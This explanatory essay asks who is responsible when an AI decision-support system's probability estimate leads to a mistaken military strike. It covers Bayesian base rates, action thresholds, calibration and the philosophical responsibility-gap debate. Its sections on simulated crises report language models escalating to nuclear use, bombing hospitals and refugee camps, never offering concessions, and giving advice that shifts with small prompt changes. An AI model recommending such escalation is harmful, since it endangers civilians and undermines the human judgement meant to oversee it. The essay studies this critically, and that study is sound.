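# Who is responsible when an AI system's probability estimate leads to escalation

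## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Governments and armed forces use software to estimate threats and suggest responses. A growing share of that software relies on artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means systems that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. A person still decides how to respond. If a wrong estimate leads to an unnecessary strike that kills people, it is not obvious who should answer for it. The candidates include the person who approved the strike, the officers who passed on the estimate, the company that built the software and the state. Philosophers, lawyers and scholars of international relations have debated versions of this question for about twenty years, at first mainly over weapons that select their own targets and more recently over systems that only advise.

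In an invented case, two neighbouring states have quarrelled for three weeks over a stretch of border. One state's prime minister meets her crisis cell, the ministers and officers who handle emergencies. The head of intelligence brings the output of a system that combines satellite images, intercepted messages and reports of troop movements. Its probability estimate (a number for how likely something is) is 82% for a missile attack within a day. The output also includes a ranked list of options, with a strike on the neighbour's launchers at the top. Nobody in the room can explain how the system arrived at 82%, but the chief of the defence staff finds it plausible because he knows that the launchers have left their base. After twenty minutes the prime minister approves the strike. It kills 140 soldiers and technicians, the neighbour retaliates, and the two countries are at war. An inquiry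 later finds that the launchers were out on an exercise, that no attack was planned, and that the foreign ministry had been notified of the exercise four days before.

The strike was an escalation, meaning a step to a higher level of force. The term also covers the first use of nuclear weapons. Because the two states were at peace, the strike was also a resort to force, which is a state's decision to start using armed force, not a choice about how to fight a war already under way.

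The prime minister gave the order, but she will reply that she acted on the best information she had. The head of intelligence will say that the agency only passed on a figure. The company will point out that its software gave a probability, and that 82% leaves an 18% chance of no attack. If all these replies hold, there is a responsibility gap, in which a serious harm calls for someone to be responsible but no one meets the conditions. The philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow made this idea prominent with arguments about learning machines and autonomous weapons.

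### Advice and automated self-defence

The software in the example is a decision-support system. It gives people analyses, predictions or recommendations but does not carry out the action itself. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes traditional versions that follow fixed rules and always give the same output for the same input, for instance by calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer versions learn from data, and people often cannot trace how they get from input to output. At the strategic level, militaries use them for early warning, simulation and comparing possible courses of action. The paper questions the word "support" because it presumes that the software helps the human decision-maker, when in some cases the software seems to reduce the human's role.

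*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways on American practice, reports that such systems are already used in war, most recently in Iran. In the typical sequence it describes, analysts receive a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. They then pick a target and ask for strike options. The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons systems but not this kind of software.

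Evidence about decisions to start a war is much thinner. The fullest account is *Computer says, “war”*, by the international politics scholars Erskine and Miller (2026). They distinguish two ways AI could enter such a decision. The first is automated self-defence, where a state in effect delegates the first use of force to a machine in certain circumstances. This could happen in response to a cyber attack or in a clash between uncrewed submarines. They cite a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which an uncrewed submarine cannot interpret a warning shot, and its failure helps to start a war. The second is advice, where a system supplies predictions or recommendations and humans remain the "final arbiters".

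Erskine and Miller call the direct use of AI in these decisions "imminent and inevitable", but concede that their proposal is speculative. They point to the wide use of such systems in other fields, the fear of falling behind an adversary, and the technology companies that now sell to defence ministries. These are reasons to expect the practice, but they don't show that any government has gone to war on a machine's recommendation. AI does already contribute indirectly, by helping to collect and analyse intelligence, and the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have reportedly tested systems meant to anticipate an adversary's attacks.

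Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI system gives advice than when it acts automatically in self-defence, although automated self-defence looks more alarming. When a machine fires on its own, nobody approved that particular act, so investigators turn to the people who built the system and switched it on. Those people made a general decision to let a machine respond to a certain kind of event, and investigators can ask whether that decision was reckless. With advice there is a human in the loop, which means that nothing happens until a person approves it. Governments value this arrangement highly, and several nuclear powers have pledged to keep it for nuclear weapons. It allows investigators to name the person who gave approval, but it doesn't show whether that person exercised any real judgement.

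Erskine and Miller argue that a leader may not understand, or be able to control, the process that produced a recommendation. There may also be more than one such process, since the United States alone has 18 intelligence organisations, each of which could run its own systems and reach its own assessment. At worst, the leader only endorses outputs that she can neither understand nor check. Rosen and Anderson-Samways make a similar point about targeting, where a human formally authorises force after the software has already framed the choice. In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, Johnson extends the concern to strategic decisions and names automation bias as one of the causes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement.

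Leaders have always acted on advice they could not verify, which should temper any claim that AI creates a wholly new problem. But ministers can question a human adviser about her reasons, dismiss her afterwards and, in a bad enough case, prosecute her, because she is a responsible person in her own right. When software does her work, ministers know no more about the reasons for the advice, and probably less, and they lose one of the people who might have answered for it. This is a difference of degree, because somebody still has to present the software's output and vouch for it.

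### Five things "responsible" can mean

Much of the disagreement in this field comes from people using the word "responsible" for several relations. The weakest is causal contribution, which means only that someone or something helped bring about the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but that alone does not make her blameworthy. In the border case, the causes include the software, its developers, the prime minister and the foreign general who chose to hold a missile exercise during a crisis.

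A decision is attributable to a person when it expresses that person's own judgement and values. The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability in the 1990s, in a debate with Susan Wolf, and thought it matters morally because such decisions show what a person stands for. If the prime minister thought hard about the 18% and concluded that she would rather risk a needless war than be attacked first, the strike is fully attributable to her. If she read the top line of the list and signed, the decision mainly expresses her readiness to defer.

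Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to others, and to face their response. Watson's version stresses the demands people make of one another and the adverse treatment that may follow a failure to meet them, so it raises questions of fairness that attributability does not. A prime minister owes parliament an account of a war even if she did everything right. AI can make that account harder to give. Erskine and Miller warn that a state that relied on an opaque system may be unable to explain, defend or even fully understand its decision.

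Culpability means deserving blame or punishment for a wrong. The foreign ministry official who left the exercise notice unread for four days may be more culpable than anyone in the crisis cell, although nobody would say that the war reflected his values. Liability is a duty to bear the cost of a harm, with or without culpability. The state might owe compensation to 140 families even if the inquiry clears every individual who took part.

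Philosophers disagree about how distinct some of these senses of responsibility are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes attributionism, along with its critics, as the view that if an action reflects a person's judgements, others may hold her accountable for it, whether or not the matter was under her control. An attributionist would readily blame a leader who treated 140 deaths lightly and would be reluctant to accept that the software excused her. Other philosophers divide the senses further and add "answerability" for a person's evaluative judgements. A claim such as "no one is responsible for this war" therefore can't be assessed until it is clear which sense is meant. The claim is false if it means that no one caused the war, may be false if it means that no one owes compensation, and might be true if it means that no one is to blame.

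### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually give two conditions for blaming someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) treats them as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The control condition requires that the person had enough control over what happened. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what she was doing and what might follow.

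In *Nicomachean Ethics* iii 1-5, Aristotle names two things that make an action involuntary, force and ignorance. Bobzien (2014), in *Choice and Moral Responsibility in Nichomachean Ethics iii 1-5*, reads those chapters primarily as a theory of what makes people responsible for their actions and their character. One of Aristotle's examples of ignorance is a man who fired a catapult when he meant only to demonstrate it. Aristotle adds that ignorance does not always excuse, and mentions laws that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offender could have stayed sober.

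Philosophers disagree about how much control a person needs to be responsible for a decision. On one view, she must have been able to do otherwise. The prime minister clearly meets this condition, because she could have waited. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza instead require that the process behind the decision was the person's own and would have responded to reasons. It is less clear that the prime minister meets this condition. If she would have approved whichever option was listed first, her approval did not respond to the reasons for and against a strike, even though no one forced her to give it. She may still be to blame for having fallen into that habit, but she would then be to blame for something she did earlier.

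The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four things a person plausibly has to be aware of to be blameworthy: what she is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the alternatives. The prime minister knew that she was ordering a strike, that it would kill people, that war might follow, and that she could hold off. But she described her act wrongly, believing that she was preventing an attack when she was starting a war. Her ignorance is odd because the estimate in front of her allowed for the possibility that no attack was coming.

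Everything then depends on whether the ignorance was itself culpable, and here the philosophy becomes contentious. Michael Zimmerman and others have developed a regress argument:

- A person who acts wrongly out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance.
- She is to blame for the ignorance only if it came from some earlier wrong act or omission, such as skipping the briefing on the system's false alarms.
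- She is to blame for skipping the briefing only if she knew at the time that this was wrong and where it might lead. If she did not know, the question moves back another step.

The argument requires blame to trace back to a moment of knowing wrongdoing. Such moments may be rare, so it would excuse many people. Its opponents reply that a person can be to blame if they were aware of the wrong in the background, or if they could have found out about it. Otherwise, they say, people could escape blame by avoiding thinking about what they are doing. The opponents seem to be right about public office, because a standard of blame should not reward a government for keeping its leaders incurious about error rates.

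Most philosophers treat the two conditions as separate, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* record that some treat knowledge as a component of control. That view is attractive when the advice comes from a machine, because it is hard to see how someone controls a decision if she cannot understand the reasons for it.

### Whether the machine could be responsible

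The usual view is that an AI system cannot itself be morally responsible. Moral responsibility requires the ability to grasp a moral requirement, reflect on one's own reasons for acting and change course as a result, which is why people do not blame small children or animals for the harm they cause. Erskine and Miller hold that today's language models imitate deliberation and judgement but possess neither. They fear that leaders who miss the difference will treat the system as the responsible party and feel "off the moral hook" themselves. Their claim about what the models lack is strong, but the usual view does not depend on the models being unintelligent. A system could forecast attacks better than any analyst and still have no reasons of its own for or against starting a war. Blaming it would also achieve little, since it has no money to compensate victims' families and no career to lose.

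A minority thinks we should leave open the possibility that an AI system could itself be responsible. The philosopher Christian List points out that people hold companies and states responsible, though they are not human beings, because they have procedures for weighing reasons and acting on them. If that is enough, a sufficiently capable AI system might one day qualify too. List would have regulators allow such systems in high-stakes settings only if they meet a standard of "moral" AI or if someone has agreed to take over the liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that the "moral" AI standard is too onerous, given the technical obstacles and the other ways of checking a system's quality. Organisations such as defence ministries could also come to have AI agents in posts that people used to hold. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to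 Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* considers such organisations and doubts that one can simply hold them responsible in the same way as human-only groups.

None of this would absolve the prime minister. List's claim is conditional, and a program that turns satellite images into a percentage and a ranked list does not come close to meeting his conditions. Even if the program met them, one party's responsibility need not shrink because another party is also responsible. For example, two people who plan a robbery together can both be fully to blame for it.

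## How a probability becomes a recommendation to escalate

People made most of the choices behind the 82% in the border case long before the crisis. They decided which data the system would use, how to turn its output into a percentage, and how high the percentage had to be before a strike went to the top of the list. The prime minister saw none of this. Different people control different parts of the process, which runs from data to a score, a probability, an action threshold, a list of options and finally an approval.

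### From data to a score

An intelligence agency usually decides which sources feed the system, and developers decide what the system learns from them. The system needs past examples to learn the signs of a coming attack, but there are few, so developers may add mobilisations and border clashes. If they include the mobilisations that led to war and leave out those that ended peacefully, the system will greatly overestimate the chance of an attack when launchers leave their base.

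The system outputs a score. A high score means the present situation resembles the past attacks in the training data more than it resembles the quiet periods. At this stage, the score only ranks situations from less to more alarming. Many systems print scores between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.9 can easily be mistaken for a 90% chance of an attack.

The ranking can also go wrong when conditions change. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data, and that operators can't always tell when this is happening. Its example is 2020, when models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail because the pandemic had changed people's habits. A warning system trained on one army's exercises could misclassify another's in the same way.

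### From a score to a probability

To turn a score into a probability, analysts need the base rate, which is how often attacks happen in comparable situations, before counting the new evidence. Suppose that an attack follows on 1 in every 1,000 days of tension like those in the border case. Suppose also that the system has an indicator, such as launchers leaving their base, that appears in 95% of cases where an attack is coming and in 2% of cases where none is. When the indicator appears, the probability of an attack is only about 4.5%, because attacks are so rare that most appearances are false alarms.

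Over 100,000 such days there would be 100 attacks, and the indicator would fire before 95 of them. There would also be 99,900 days with no attack coming, and the indicator would fire on 2% of those, which is 1,998. Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts would be real, or about 4.5%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer directly:

P(attack | alert) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.045

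The alert has made an attack about 45 times as likely as before, but it started out very unlikely.

If a second indicator has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first indicator's, it would also fire in about 90 of the 95 real cases and only 40 of the 1,998 false ones. About 69% of the double alerts (90 of 130) would then be real attacks, so the two alerts together make an attack more likely than not, even though each means little on its own.

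This only works if the alerts are independent. If both draw on the same satellite image, the second will fire whenever the first does and add no information. The true probability is then still about 4.5%, while the screen shows 69%. Even if the second indicator repeats just half of the first one's false alarms, the probability is only about 8%. Whoever combines the sources has to decide how far they overlap, and independence is the easiest assumption to program. People can also count the same evidence twice without any software. The chief of the defence staff found the 82% plausible because he knew that the launchers had left their base, but the system had very likely taken that into account already.

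The base rate is also a choice, because someone has to decide which situations are comparable. An analyst who counts only days on which the two governments have exchanged threats might get 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 1,000. A single alert would then mean a 71% chance of attack. Both analysts could defend their figure, and there are too few wars between any two neighbours to show which is right. In practice, a developer or an agency statistician probably fixes the number when setting up the system, and the minister who reads the percentage years later has no reason to ask about it.

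### From a probability to a recommendation

A probability does not recommend anything until someone weighs the two possible mistakes against each other. Write p for the probability of an attack, L_false for the loss from a mistaken strike and L_miss for the loss from a missed attack. If the state strikes, it does so by mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × L_false. If it holds, the expected loss is p × L_miss. A strike has the lower expected loss when

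(1 − p) × L_false < p × L_miss

which rearranges to

p > p*, where p* = L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

The action threshold p* depends only on how bad a mistaken strike is compared with a missed attack. If they are equally bad, p* is 0.5, and at 69% the system recommends a strike. If a mistaken strike is four times as bad, p* is 0.8, and at 69% the system recommends holding. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the recommendation depends partly on a value judgement. In the border case, 82% is enough for a strike if a needless war is four times as bad as a missed attack. If it is five times as bad, the threshold is 83%, and 82% is not enough.

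The formula can also justify striking on very weak evidence. Planners who fear losing their whole missile force to a first strike might regard missing a real attack as 25 times as bad as striking by mistake. Their threshold would be just under 4%, so a single alert with a 4.5% probability of attack would be enough to recommend a strike, even though about 95 of every 100 such strikes would be mistakes.

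The ratio reflects how a government weighs different people's lives as well as how cautious it is. A missed attack mostly kills its own citizens, while a mistaken strike begins by killing foreigners. A ministry that gives its own people's lives twice the weight of other people's will therefore have a lower threshold than one that counts them equally. How to weigh those lives seems like a question for an elected government, but a supplier may have settled it with a default setting. Even if nobody chose a threshold, the system still has one in effect, and it implies a ratio. For example, software that recommends striking at 69% and above treats a mistaken strike as a little over twice as bad as a missed attack.

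The formula treats p as fixed, although preparations for a strike may frighten the neighbour into attacking. It also includes only two choices, to strike or to hold, when the best option in a real crisis is often to find out more. A telephone call to the foreign ministry would have taken the prime minister a few minutes and revealed the exercise.

Such a call helps only if someone thinks of it, so the list of options matters. Military planners usually write the list, but software is taking over some of the drafting. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) separates systems that organise battlefield data from those that also propose courses of action. Thunderforge, a project of the US Defense Innovation Unit, is one of the clearest examples of the second kind. The unit chose a team including Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril to build it. Thunderforge is meant to draft operations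 plans and orders and to test possible courses of action in automated wargames, at first for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

The options such a system produces depend on what its developers reward. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language models in military decision-making, notes that evaluators mostly judge these systems by tactical success. A system that scores well by inflicting casualties or taking ground may favour plans of attrition, and this scoring does not particularly reward suggestions to contact the other side.

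The leader makes the last choice, including whether to approve the recommendation, how long to spend on it and what to ask. She can ask better questions if the agency shows her the base rate and the threshold along with the percentage. If it shows only 82% and a ranked list, she may read the ranking as a finding about the enemy, when part of it is somebody's opinion about which mistake is worse.

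### Why nobody can test the percentage

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather service is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which it forecasts an 80% chance of rain. Weather services make forecasts every day and soon find out whether it rained, so they can check their calibration and correct their methods, but nobody can do the same for forecasts of the outbreak of war.

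Suppose that a warning system has put the probability of an attack at 80% on ten occasions and that attacks followed on eight of them. This record matches the estimate exactly, but with so few cases the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere between about 44% and 97%. To estimate it to within five percentage points, the agency would need around 250 warnings at 80%, with attacks following about 200 of them. At one attack per 1,000 days of tension, collecting that many cases would take about 550 years, even if the system gave 80% before every attack.

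When governments act on a warning, they also make it harder to tell whether the warning was correct. If a strike destroys the launchers, nobody learns whether they would have fired. If a state puts its forces on alert and no attack comes, the warning may have been false, or the alert may have deterred the attack.

Developers can instead run the system on old crises or test it on frequent events like troop movements. These tests are worth doing, but both have limits. Developers know how the old crises ended and may have built the system around them, and success in predicting troop movements is weak evidence that the system can predict a decision to start a war. Probasco and colleagues draw a comparison with weather forecasts, which are reliable only about a week ahead even though people have observed the weather for a long time, measure it well and understand its physics. They also report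 research showing that developers have adequately validated few existing combat models other than those based on physics. More data would not entirely solve the problem. Someone who tosses a fair coin thousands of times can be very confident that heads comes up half the time and still be unable to predict the next toss.

Good calibration would not be enough, because a system that gave a 0.1% chance of attack every day would match the base rate in the example exactly but never warn anyone.

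The figure is even harder to interpret when it comes from a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. When a user asks how likely an attack is, the model generates "82%" the same way it generates the rest of its answer, from patterns in its training text and the wording of the question. It may do so without using any base rate, error rate or count of past cases. Researchers can check whether such figures match actual frequencies on questions with known answers. Sometimes they may match well, but this doesn't guarantee that they will for questions about war.

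An agency could instead put the same question to the model many times and report how often it gives each answer. That produces a real frequency, but only of the model's answers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for advice on nuclear policy and ran every prompt five times with the options in random order. On prompts about whether to escalate, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. An officer who asked once would not know whether asking again would have produced different advice, and even five matching answers could all be wrong.

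### Language models in simulated crises

A language model asked for a recommendation can go straight from a description of the crisis to an option without anyone stating the losses or setting a threshold. The only way to learn how readily it escalates is to observe its behavior. Researchers have done this in simulations since about 2023, and the results are worrying, although they are partly due to how the simulations were designed.

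The best-known early experiment is by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They had a language model play the leaders of eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. They ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. No model de-escalated to a statistically significant degree in any scenario, and the countries tended to build up their armed forces even when no country had attacked another. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7%.

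The rare cases matter because one is enough for a catastrophe. Rivera and colleagues were also troubled by how abruptly the violence rose. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the escalation score, a weighted count of hostile actions, rose by more than half in a single turn. They found no pattern that would have made these jumps predictable.

Newer models escalated much further in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models at a time played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose what to announce and what to do. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose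 it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, only because random accidents in the game pushed its less extreme choices up to the maximum. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

The 95% is less surprising given the game's rules. In each turn the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. By those rules, a model that used nuclear weapons was playing well. But the rules can't explain everything, because under the same rules GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the time limit may not be the only cause of the difference.

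In one scenario, which is close to the border case, the models received intelligence that an enemy nuclear attack might be imminent, but it was of only moderate confidence and had significant gaps. Claude did nothing at first, on the grounds that acting on flawed intelligence could cause the war it was trying to prevent, though it later escalated and won. Gemini, in a game against GPT-5.2, chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. In effect, the two models applied very different thresholds, which nobody had set, to the same kind of warning.

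The models' forecasts were not a reliable guide either. Each had a confidence rating of high, medium or low, which is too vague to test for calibration. The forecasts were often fairly accurate until a deadline approached. In one final turn, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would make a maximum conventional effort, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign.

Drinkall adapted the earlier eight-country design to test which targets models would bomb in an air conflict. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each ran 30 simulations with six countries. Llama attacked at least one purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in about two thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth. Expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These results are evidence about the choice of targets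 within a conflict, not about the decision to start one. Half of the 30 available actions were strikes, which Drinkall accepts may have encouraged aggression. Real lists of options that consist largely of strikes will also tend to produce strikes.

The study by Jensen and colleagues is the closest to decision support, because the models advised a state instead of playing its leader. It is also the largest, with 151 scenarios and about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only threats. Gemini recommended use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. For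 three of them, the rate rose when the researchers added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Some of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells software of this kind to the US military, but they do not argue that any of the models is fit to advise on nuclear decisions.

Small changes in instructions can matter even more. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country on its last move against an opponent that could not retaliate, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. When the country was already winning and had no need to strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the English figure to 93%. Five of the other models recommended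 launching in most runs whatever the language. The high rates are weak evidence about a real crisis, because the scenario was a board game in which a launch guaranteed victory at no risk, and the models were told that the leadership expected to win. The jump from 40% to 93% is more informative, because the person who adds such a line to a system's instructions might regard it as a technical detail.

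### What the simulations leave out

None of these experiments tested a system that an armed force actually uses. The researchers used models available to the public or to outside researchers, while a defence ministry might retrain a model on classified material, restrict what it may suggest or connect it to other software. Those changes could make the model more or less cautious. Many warning systems are not language models, and the simulations provide no evidence about them. The models also change quickly, and Payne expected newer versions to soon replace the ones he tested.

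It is also hard to say how much escalation is too much. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to grade the models against, and they accept that advising different states differently may be sound strategy. It is better to compare the models with people. Rivera and colleagues note that human players in similar wargames tend to be more cautious than their models were, and Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. But those experts were also playing a game, and nobody knows how they or the models would behave with real missiles.

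For judging responsibility, the experiments' largest omission is the person who approves the recommendation. In the wargames, the models' choices took effect immediately, and in the advice studies, nobody received the advice. The experiments can therefore show how often a model would rank a strike first, but not how often a prime minister would reject it.

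## The argument that no one is responsible, and whether it covers advice

According to one of the most discussed arguments in the ethics of AI, there may be no one to blame when a learning machine causes harm. Philosophers developed this argument mainly for machines that act on their own, so it may not apply to machines that only advise. A prime minister who follows a machine's recommendation, for example, could have rejected it, and so seems the obvious person to blame.

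### Matthias on learning machines

The argument comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Matthias starts with ordinary machines, where it is usually clear who is responsible for an accident. The manufacturer describes in a manual how the device behaves, and an operator who follows the manual takes over control of the device and, with it, responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

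Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that learn to predict where people will be waiting. One day they leave an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost to his company. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Better programming would not have removed all such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error must sometimes fail.

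The argument has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. So they are not responsible for what it does in that case.
4. The machine is not a moral agent, so it is not responsible either.
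5. So, if there are no other candidates, no one is responsible.

The first premise combines the control and knowledge conditions, and few people dispute it. The argument depends mostly on the second, which Matthias supports with a history of programming in which programmers gradually lose control. They could read and correct every rule in an old expert system, a program that reasons from written rules. A neural network stores what it has learned across a large table of numbers, and its makers can find out what is there only by testing it. If the system keeps learning after delivery, their tests go out of date.

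Matthias offers little defence of the fourth premise, which Buddeberg's *Shared responsibility for the use of AI* also describes as the majority position.

Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that it sometimes cannot justly hold anyone responsible for what they do. He thinks people depend on them too much to give them up.

One of Matthias's examples is closer to the border case than the lifts are, because the system gives a diagnosis. It looks for lung cancer in images of biopsies, in places that have no senior pathologist. Its makers designed it to miss very few cancers, even though this meant more false alarms. Matthias thinks they chose the less dangerous error and are therefore not to blame when the system tells a healthy patient that she has cancer. He considers having an expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but rejects the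 idea because the system exists for places without experts.

Neither point applies well to war. A prime minister has experts in the room. A false alarm about a missile attack can start a war, so it is not clearly the less dangerous error. Developers who tune a warning system to miss almost nothing have made a choice that others can reasonably criticise.

### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to weapons. He imagines an uncrewed aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face one in this case.

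The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have told the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyers took on that risk. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices its programmers neither foresaw nor encouraged. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom nobody holds responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

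The commanding officer sent the aircraft into battle knowing that something might go wrong. An officer who orders artillery fire also knows that some shells may land off target, and she is responsible for any deaths they cause. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but not for weapons that really choose their own targets, because the officer would then risk punishment for choices she did not control.

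Sparrow argues that holding the machine responsible makes sense only if it can be punished. Destroying it might satisfy people's anger, but punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move others to sympathy or remorse. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and an army would gain nothing by sending it to fight instead of soldiers. Sparrow expects military robots to stay in an uneasy middle position, like child soldiers, whose commanders do not fully control them and who are too young to answer for what they do.

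Sparrow goes further than Matthias and concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because fighting a war justly requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that an army that ignores this requirement treats its enemies like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. Sparrow presents this as a rule about conduct within a war, but his reasons apply at least as well to starting one. The families of the 140 people killed in the border case could demand the same explanation.

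*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that Sparrow is mainly concerned with who deserves punishment. So even if his argument succeeds, someone could still have a duty to explain the strike or compensate the families.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the debate has focused too much on blame and on machines that learn. They distinguish four gaps and argue that each has several causes, some much older than AI. A large bureaucracy with simple software can also produce these gaps.

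A culpability gap opens when something has gone wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Matthias and Sparrow describe this gap. In the border case, the prime minister might say that she trusted her head of intelligence, who trusted a system that had passed its tests, and that the system's developers could not have known this exercise would look like an attack. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on such excuses have less reason to be careful. The public may also look for a scapegoat.

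A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their reasons to one another. The standard example is a doctor who cannot tell a patient why the software produced a diagnosis. In the crisis cell, the foreign minister might ask why the figure is 82% and not 40%. She wants to understand the figure before she gives her opinion, not to accuse anyone, but the head of intelligence cannot explain it.

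A public accountability gap concerns officials who must explain themselves to a body such as a parliament, which can question them, judge their answers and impose consequences. Software shifts discretion from the officials who handle cases to programmers and data analysts, whom the public never sees and who often work for private companies. Parliament can summon the prime minister, but the person who chose the base rate may be a contractor's statistician, and the contractor may refuse to disclose how the system works. Similarly, in some American states, private contractors could not or would not explain mistakes made by welfare software.

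An active responsibility gap opens when people do not realise that they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. In the border case, the company's engineers may think that their job ends with accurate predictions, while the intelligence agency regards the action threshold as a technical setting. Nobody has the task of comparing warnings with the foreign ministry's notices of exercises. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe soldiers who know the law but misuse a new weapon because they lack training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. An analyst who doubts the 82% estimate but does not want to contradict a minister is in a similar position.

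Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that such distinctions may only add confusion, because after a harm people first want to know whom to blame. That may be true of Sparrow's bombed column, but it is less true of advice. Putting a person in charge of the decision helps settle who is to blame, but does much less to settle who can explain the estimate or whose job it was to check it.

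### The person who approved

The obvious reply to Matthias is that the software in the border case only made a recommendation. The prime minister knew she was ordering a strike, had twenty minutes to think, and could have refused.

This reply seriously weakens the second premise. The lifts' unpredictability mattered because nobody could intervene between the system's choice and the harm. A recommendation may be just as unpredictable, but the prime minister can read it before anything happens. She doesn't need to predict what the machine will do, because it has already done it, and it has only displayed text on a screen.

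The prime minister could not tell whether the recommendation was right. Someone could try to extend the argument to advice by substituting this for the second premise, but it supports a weaker excuse. People constantly act on claims they cannot check themselves, and it often seems fair to blame them for acting too hastily. She also knew that the system gave an 18% chance of no attack. This does not settle whether a known risk of error excuses her, but she was plainly better placed than the lifts' manufacturer.

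The second premise is not much stronger for the company. Its developers could not have predicted this particular false alarm, but they could have predicted that there would be some, and perhaps roughly how many. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a note because a statistic about how well most lifts perform is no guarantee against errors. True, but responsibility does not usually require certainty. A company does something wrong if it knows that most of its system's alerts will be false and sells the system to a government as a reliable basis for strikes, even if it cannot say which alert will lead to deaths.

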